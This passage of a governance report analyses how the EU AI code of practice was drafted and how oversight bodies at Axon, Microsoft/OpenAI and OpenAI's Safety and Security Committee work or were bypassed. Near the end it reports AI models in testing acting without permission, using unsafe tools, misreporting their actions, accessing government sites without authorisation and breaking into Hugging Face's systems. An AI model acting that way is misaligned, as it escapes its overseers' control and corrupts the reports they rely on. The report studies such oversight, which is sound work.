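The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to judge whether the finished code was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Formally, they could only accept or reject the code, but both could raise objections much earlier because the AI Office gave the chairs legal advice throughout and the chairs met the Board's representatives between drafts. The Commission had confirmed the code by 1 August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025,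 *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

### What changed between the drafts

The strictest parts of the code apply only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Four of these provisions changed as follows:

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
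| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" testing of all these models | Only for some risks | Harder to avoid than in the second draft | Required, with two exceptions |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before release | By release | By release | By release |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list of risks | On the main list | For "potential consideration" | Not on the main list |
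| Harmful manipulation | On the main list | On the main list | On the main list | On the main list |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. Providers objected that outside testing was still an immature field, and feared the rule would in effect require them to get approval before releasing a model. Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

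In the second draft, the chairs described both positions and proposed a rule that fell between them. A company would need outside assessors for a particular risk if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself, or if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment.

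The third draft made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed these changes but thought the safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft.

An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final code instead requires outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

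Providers got more of what they wanted on the timing of safety reports. The first draft required them to send these reports to the AI Office before releasing a model. The second draft required the reports only by the time of release. The chairs explained that providers had worried that an earlier deadline might suggest that releases needed approval. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the drafters themselves said whose concern led to the change.

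The evidence is less clear for the list of risks. The first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination, and said companies "may" identify others, such as large-scale surveillance or harm to fundamental rights. The second draft named five, because it treated automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight. It also committed companies to considering other risks to fundamental rights, which was a little stronger than saying they "may" identify them.

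*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that discrimination should move to the optional risks. The third draft made that change, so companies would have to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

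In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), civil society participants protested that the draft included fundamental rights only for information. Members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

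The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, but does not show that they caused the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, but the second draft had attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies. The chairs could have noticed this mismatch without any lobbying.

The industry paper on the third draft made a similar argument about harmful manipulation. It said that this risk should also become optional because it was not specific to high-impact capabilities and depended heavily on how a company built the model into a product. The chairs kept manipulation on the main list. If they had simply given providers what they asked for, they would have moved both risks off it.

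On copyright, providers got part of what they wanted. The second draft required due diligence on the copyright status of third-party datasets. Google and Microsoft said the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof. Another unsigned industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, made the same argument and asked the chairs to delete two measures. The third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets.

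### Two opposite complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. The roughly 350 other organisations had to submit questions before meetings through an online platform, where participants could vote for their favourites. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves, and according to the two groups' sources, they did not receive minutes of the provider workshops despite a promise to share them.

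Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the procedure, in which providers attended dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. A better defence, found in the same description, is that the code is mainly addressed to providers. They know best whether a proposed test is feasible.

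In the second draft, the chairs had already answered some of the criticism, writing that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests, and that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. This is relevant to whether they were biased, but unequal access can also affect drafters with no financial interest in the result.

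Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, since just over 30 of the nearly 400 approved organisations (about 8 per cent) were invited to the provider workshops. Greater numbers could help when participants voted on which questions to discuss, but there was no vote on the text, so time with the drafters was probably more useful.

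*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners also objected to the consultancies the AI Office had hired to help, and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already working on the code. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. There is no evidence that they slanted any summaries. However, drafters with three weeks to deal with 354 submissions would have had to rely partly on summaries, so whoever wrote them could have affected which comments the drafters noticed.

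Influence is hardest to trace in the last stage of drafting. Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the next public text was the final code in July. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Comparing the third draft with the final code shows what changed, but not who asked for the changes.

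### The right not to sign

Even without access to meetings, providers would have had an advantage because the Commission needed them to sign the code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. Google also expressed doubts. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign".

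Other participants could threaten to leave, but the threat gave them much less influence. Reporters Without Borders walked out, which may have made the process look less legitimate but did not reduce the number of companies that would follow the code. Some groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them.

How much a company can gain by threatening not to sign depends on what happens if it refuses, much as Oregon voters' choices depended on what would happen to their schools. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies.

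Suppose the code's strictness can range from 0 to 100. Companies A, B and C would sign a code with a strictness of up to 40, 60 and 75 respectively, because beyond those limits signing would be more burdensome than refusing. If the drafters need all three signatures, they cannot go above 40. If they can do without A, they can go up to 60. A's threat to refuse therefore affects the text only if the drafters think A's signature is worth a weaker code. If tougher enforcement made refusal more burdensome and raised each company's limit by 15 points, the drafters could get all three signatures at a strictness of 55.

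In 2025, refusing to sign the code still carried little immediate risk. Verdict reported that the AI Office could not enforce the rules for new models until August 2026, or for existing models until August 2027. The US Mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code, which may have made companies doubt that the Commission would punish American firms for refusing.

Companies also had good reasons to sign. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. However, Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signing does not bring a presumption of conformity. Signing therefore offers less legal protection than following a harmonised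 standard.

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The option to sign a single chapter weakens some of the threats companies can make during drafting. If companies had been required to accept or reject the whole code, one that disliked the copyright rules could have withheld its safety commitments too, and the drafters might have softened the copyright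 chapter to keep those commitments.

Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article. Meta's refusal suggests that the drafters did not give it everything it wanted and that they could manage without its signature. Google may have signed because the changes satisfied it, or it may have intended to sign all along.

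### Since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. A few days earlier, Meta had still not signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission said providers of the most advanced models had to address threats to fundamental rights as well as the dangers on the code's main list, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). Companies that persuaded the chairs to shorten that list may therefore have gained less than they hoped.

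The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor discussed compliance informally with the AI Office.

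The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety requests. If the AI Office also asks non-signers about outside evaluations, and expects roughly what the code requires, refusing to sign will spare a company few obligations. A non-signer also has no place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which discusses how to apply the code. Refusal was probably most useful as a threat before July 2025, while the chairs could still change the text.

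## Two company review boards that were bypassed: Axon, and Microsoft with OpenAI

A company that sets up its own review board has much more control over it than any single company had over the drafting of the EU code of practice, because it usually chooses the members, decides what they see and can ignore their advice. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. The board voted against a small trial of Taser-equipped drones, and less than three weeks later Axon announced a bigger plan for such drones. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new AI models. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without that board's approval.

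### Axon's vote on Taser drones

Axon sells body cameras and the Tasers that about 94 per cent of US police agencies use. In 2021 it told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to drones and robots. The fullest account of what followed is *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report that nine former board members wrote with the Policing Project at New York University. It is one side's account, though it also explains why four members supported a trial.

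The board spent more than a year on the project. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so police who face an armed person often use a gun instead. With Axon's agreement, the board considered using the drones only in this situation, where the case for them seemed strongest. The members first designed a pilot programme with strict safeguards. For example, a drone could not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the use of force was lawful, and Axon would disable the drones of any customer that misused them. The board then voted on whether Axon should run the pilot if it adopted every safeguard.

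The board voted eight to four against the pilot, in a vote that Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* dates to May 2022. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The eight opponents doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The pilot was designed around an ideal police agency, but the United States has some 18,000 agencies that vary widely in quality. Axon could vet an agency but not every officer it later hired, and a study of Florida found that almost 1,100 previously fired officers were working for the state's police agencies in an average year.

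If seven of the twelve votes were enough for a recommendation, each member had a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 0.23 over what the board recommended, but zero over what Axon built, because the vote did not bind the company. The resigning members wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon might have gone ahead with the pilot regardless of the vote, so they had been firm about the safeguards it would need. Even members who opposed the pilot therefore had a reason to help design it.

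### A different plan, less than three weeks later

On 2 June 2022, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The plan differed from the pilot in almost every respect:

| | Pilot the board reviewed | Plan Axon announced |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An alternative to police guns | Stopping mass shootings |
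| Where the drones would be | With police in a few cities | Installed in schools and other public places |
| Who would fly them | An officer at the scene | A remote operator |
| Cameras | Video of each incident | Permanent networks streaming live video |
| Board's part | A year of review and a vote | Notice shortly before the announcement |

Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, later said he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board. Friedman said in remarks quoted by NCJA that the board's operating principles required that consultation.

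Nine board members resigned on 6 June. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives the board's size as 13, but the members themselves counted 12. If they were right, at least one of the nine had voted for the pilot, since only eight had voted against it. That member would then have been willing to accept Taser drones under strict conditions, but not to stay on a board that Axon had bypassed.

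Smith presented the announcement as a way to start a debate, calling for "a robust public discussion" about how to introduce the drones ethically (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). After the resignations, he said it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so it had no reason to rush (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Friedman's point is strong, because waiting a few weeks for the board would hardly have delayed the drones, although Axon would have lost some of the public attention that followed Uvalde.

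Within days of the announcement, Axon paused the project. The board's vote had not stopped the company from announcing the drones, but the resignations may have contributed to the pause. Public criticism came at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the resignations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director sat on the board, thanked both the members who resigned and the people who had objected on social media (EFF (2022)).

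The board disbanded soon after the resignations, but Axon did not give up on armed drones. By January 2023, Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to try to make the idea more acceptable, according to Friedman and colleagues. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes the halt as temporary and reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The purchase alone does not show that Axon meant to put Tasers on those drones.

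### Advice that Axon did follow

The board had influenced Axon before. In their resignation statement, the nine members credited the board with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a new tool that collected social media data. They also said Axon had promoted legislation on licence plate readers and set up a group of community representatives to comment on its products.

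The members had an obvious interest in showing that their work had mattered, and some of these examples are better evidence than others. Face recognition was one of the board's first subjects, and the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) made recommendations on it. But Axon might have left face recognition out anyway, for instance because it doubted the technology or feared bad publicity. The social media tool is more convincing because Axon had created it before withdrawing it. In the debate over hidden power, Dahl's side asked for this kind of evidence, in which someone drops a specific proposal of their own.

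It is reasonable for such boards to be only advisory. Axon is responsible for its products, and a company might never show its early plans to outsiders who could forbid them. The members accepted these terms and had stayed when Axon rejected their advice earlier. Axon was therefore entitled to disregard the eight votes against the pilot. But it had also promised to consult the board before making such announcements, and it broke that promise. A duty to consult can be valuable even if the advice is not binding, because it gives members time to object before the company commits itself publicly.

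### The joint board at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before they first released a model or used it in a product. Staff then documented in detail the model's risks and how they had measured and addressed them, including the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product.

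Microsoft described the board without naming its members or giving a voting rule, so nobody can calculate a power index from that description. If a release needed the consent of both companies, each had a veto, but only over models that reached the board.

Microsoft apparently bypassed the joint board at least once. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors. By late November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft's Bing chatbot launched in Western countries, people testing it in India had begun to complain about it on the company's support forum, according to Futurism. Their complaints probably arose from the same test. When one of them, named Gupta, suggested sharing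 screenshots of the chatbot's hostile replies, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt" (Fortune (2023)).

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some staff thought Microsoft had not properly tested a new version of GPT-4 before putting it into Bing, and that Microsoft at first denied this. The denial did not settle whether the board had approved the test in India, since Microsoft could have tested the model thoroughly without asking the board.

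OpenAI also had doubts about the wider launch and warned Microsoft that the chatbot could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, but Microsoft released it anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. OpenAI may have given this warning outside the board, but either way it had no effective veto over what Microsoft did with the model.

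### Who reported the board's decisions

In the same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025). This account closely matches the summary of Hagey's book and may come from the same reporting, so it is weak independent confirmation.

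Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge the models' risks. Directors in that position have to rely heavily on other people's approvals. If Toner had not checked, the directors would have treated two enhancements as approved, whether Altman made a mistake or deliberately misled them.

In 2024, OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. It pointed to an independent review, which had found that concerns about product safety were not why the directors briefly removed Altman in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024). But that finding is about the directors' reasons, and it does not show whether the joint board had approved one enhancement or all three.

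More evidence came out in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked if Altman had been telling the truth. According to AI Directory, she checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board. Both articles describe the board as internal to OpenAI, so it may not have been the joint board with Microsoft.

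Musk's lawyer instead claimed that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that directors should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. If this was the model Murati meant, her account contradicts the lawyer's claim. Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but his claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity, so the verdict is little evidence about the safety board.

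If the lawyers really could exempt a model, they could decide which models the board reviewed, and so could anyone able to persuade colleagues that the lawyers had granted an exemption. Suppose a company has 20 models to release and its board would reject four of them. If staff skip the board for four models chosen at random, those four will include, on average, fewer than one that the board would have rejected. If they skip it for exactly the four it would reject, the board will approve all 16 models it sees, and its perfect approval record will look like evidence of careful engineering.

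It is unclear what became of the joint board. In 2023 Microsoft expected the process to continue and change over time. By 2026, each company described its own procedures. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. These separate procedures would let each company assess its models without a joint review, though they do not rule one out.

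### Resigning and speaking out

A board member who is outvoted, or whose board never got to vote, can still resign or go public. The effect depends on how much the company cares about losing the member or facing criticism.

A threat to resign is most useful before the company acts. Suppose a company would gain 10 from an announcement but lose 15 if most of its board left in protest. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will leave, its expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so it goes ahead. If it were certain that they would leave, it would wait. Axon's board members pleaded with the company before its announcement, but its quick retreat suggests it had underestimated the reaction.

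Members who resign also lose their future influence. Those who left Axon's board had valued seeing the company's plans early because they could warn the public and lawmakers. Once they had left, Axon could develop its next product without their seeing it and choose new advisers who were less likely to quit.

Whether board members can speak publicly can also depend on the company's cooperation. Axon's board members had signed agreements not to disclose the company's future products. Axon had agreed to let them publish a report on the drones, and its announcement freed them to discuss whatever it had made public. If Axon had kept the project secret and withdrawn its consent to the report, speaking out could have breached those agreements.

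Most of the Axon board members who resigned had careers elsewhere, such as law professors or campaigners. One of them, Miles Brundage, was head of policy research at OpenAI. People who review models for their own employer have more to lose. According to the whistleblowers in Platformer's report, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Axon's members made their objections public within four days of the announcement. The dispute over the test in India became public more than a year after it took place, when publicity could no longer affect the release of GPT-4.

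## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a right to halt releases that others prepare

Axon's ethics board could only advise, and Microsoft apparently bypassed the joint board it ran with OpenAI. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors of the company's non-profit parent, has a stronger formal right. It can halt the release of a model that the company's managers think is ready. The managers still choose which models to build and when to propose a release, and their staff run most of the tests.

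### From recommendations to a right to halt

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He was no longer on the committee that September, when it gained the power to delay releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

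Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority over launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the other directors disagreed.

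The committee's authority became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Delaware News (2025) lists the same power among Delaware's terms.

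The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair cannot be one of these directors but may attend their board meetings and receives the information they regularly get.

No outside party guaranteed Axon's promise to consult its board. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the memorandum.

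### The path to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the ordinary procedure. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology, for example, if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model that reaches a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development.

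Staff test each new frontier model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and its chair. Under the framework, they can decide without the group, so that it cannot "filibuster".

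| Stage | Who starts it | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff preparing a release | Staff who run the tests | The advisory group, on whether the model has crossed a threshold | The model should not go out |
| Advice | Staff, by submitting reports | Staff, and outside experts if the group wants them | The advisory group, with its chair having the last word | Managers can decide without advice |
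| Release | Managers | The advisory group | The chief executive or a delegate | No release |
| Oversight | The committee, or managers who brief it | Mainly managers, with some contact with safety staff | The committee | Release, unless it needs the committee's approval |

The last cell is uncertain because the documents describe the committee's power differently. Under the framework, the committee "can review decisions", so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. With an approval right, the release would have to wait until the committee approved it. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the contract that was to contain this right, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. In practice, some releases do seem to wait for the committee, since Kolter testified in May 2026 that its requests for more data before its "final review" had caused delays.

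The framework predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Under the 2025 text, managers decide on such revisions after hearing from the advisory group, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee would approve its rules for launches. The memorandum lets the committee halt a release even when the model crosses no threshold, so managers cannot reduce that power by raising the thresholds.

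### How far the one-proposer model fits

Only OpenAI's managers can propose a release, just as only Oregon's school boards could propose a budget. The committee cannot put forward a different model or order the company to build a safer one. But it can set conditions, which Oregon's voters could not.

Suppose the strength of a model's safeguards ranges from 0 to 100. The managers want 40 and would rather shelve the model than go above 60. The committee wants 70 and thinks shelving the model would be as bad as releasing it with safeguards of 30. If the committee could only accept or reject, the managers would propose 40 and the committee would accept. Because the committee can also require stronger safeguards, it can insist on 60, the most the managers will accept.

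To get safeguards of 60, the committee has to know how strong the safeguards are and the strongest level the managers would accept, and it learns both largely from the managers. If their report makes safeguards of 45 look like 60, the committee will approve 45. The managers may also claim that anything above 50 would ruin the product. Controlling the information therefore lets managers regain some of what they lose when the committee sets conditions.

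The committee's willingness to halt a release may also depend on OpenAI's competitors. If a rival has already released a similar model with weak safeguards, a halt prevents less harm. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in that situation if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

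The committee can also revisit a decision after a release, because it receives reports on how the model behaves in use. By then, customers may depend on the model and some harm may already have happened. The right to reopen a decision is therefore less valuable than the right to delay a release, at least for the most serious risks.

### The board's dismissal of Altman

Before the committee existed, OpenAI's directors used a much more drastic power than halting a release. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

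Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, had long considered dismissing Altman and testified that his concerns about Altman's leadership went back about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous model.

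Altman's dismissal shows that a valid vote can achieve little if the people who have to live with it refuse to cooperate. The directors had the votes to dismiss him but could not make employees accept the decision. Employees and investors got the directors to reverse it without winning a vote, by making the consequences of the dismissal bad enough.

A halt to one release would probably meet less resistance, because it would leave the chief executive in place and might last only a few weeks. Some employees might welcome it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier by October 2026. Investors waiting for revenue from the model would be less likely to approve.

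### Two requests for delay, and a model that managers held back

The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, he reported no pushback from the company.

This is sworn testimony, so it is good evidence that the committee was not wholly passive. But it is uncertain which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted and whether they came before or after the memorandum. Managers may not have pushed back because they respected the committee's authority, or because they were already inclined to wait, in which case the requests changed little. Neither request is known to have halted a release that managers were determined to make.

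OpenAI faced a harder decision in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that point until it had specified suitable safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) said early evidence about Astra had made work on its safeguards more urgent, and it paused some of the training and testing.

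OpenAI then released the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview*. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising these protections when it should have set the standard beforehand. The committee did not stop the release, but it may have asked for some of the protections. If so, its influence would appear in those protections and not in the release date.

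On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task in tests without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

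Managers seem to have decided on the delay themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and quotes Jain. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the company's researchers raised the concerns. Neither article mentions the committee. Under the framework, the decision would have belonged to Altman or a delegate. The committee may have been involved privately, but these reports give no reason to credit it with the delay.

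Managers had other reasons for caution that week. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after its AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Any of these could have made a delay more attractive, even without the committee.

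The power to halt releases also does little about dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the models crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

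The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have ordered a stop if somebody had told it about the danger. It is not known whether anybody did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation, which would give it influence over the next tests but was too late to affect these.

### Who sits on the committee

The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, which in theory gives it a strong way to back up the committee. But when Not For Private Gain published its analysis in September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The group counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, a member of the committee in 2024, whose company runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.

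Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To counter this, directors must consider only the mission in safety matters and receive annual training on their duties, although the company's own compliance chief helps provide the training. The overlap also lets directors learn about the company's plans early, because they attend its board meetings. A wholly separate committee would depend even more on briefings.

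In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum had called for the foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who served only the foundation, and Christiano appears to be that director.

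In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

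An additional member can matter even if the power index does not change. Suppose the four members from 2024 are still on the committee and it decides by simple majority. A halt needed three of four votes before Christiano joined and now needs three of five. Each member's Penrose-Banzhaf index is 3/8 in both cases. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board. If Kolter wanted a halt, he previously needed two of those three to agree, but with Christiano's support he now needs only one. If each of the three had an independent one-in-four chance of agreeing, the chance of a halt would rise from 16 to 58 per cent.

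The result depends on whether a release goes ahead by default or needs the committee's approval. If it needs approval, Kolter and one other member could block it even before Christiano joined, by denying it a third vote. The chance of blocking it would then be 58 per cent both before and after Christiano joined. The unpublished contract could therefore matter as much as a new member.

### Who tells the committee about problems

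The members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". A committee without its own staff can still question managers, but it needs someone else to tell it about problems their reports leave out.

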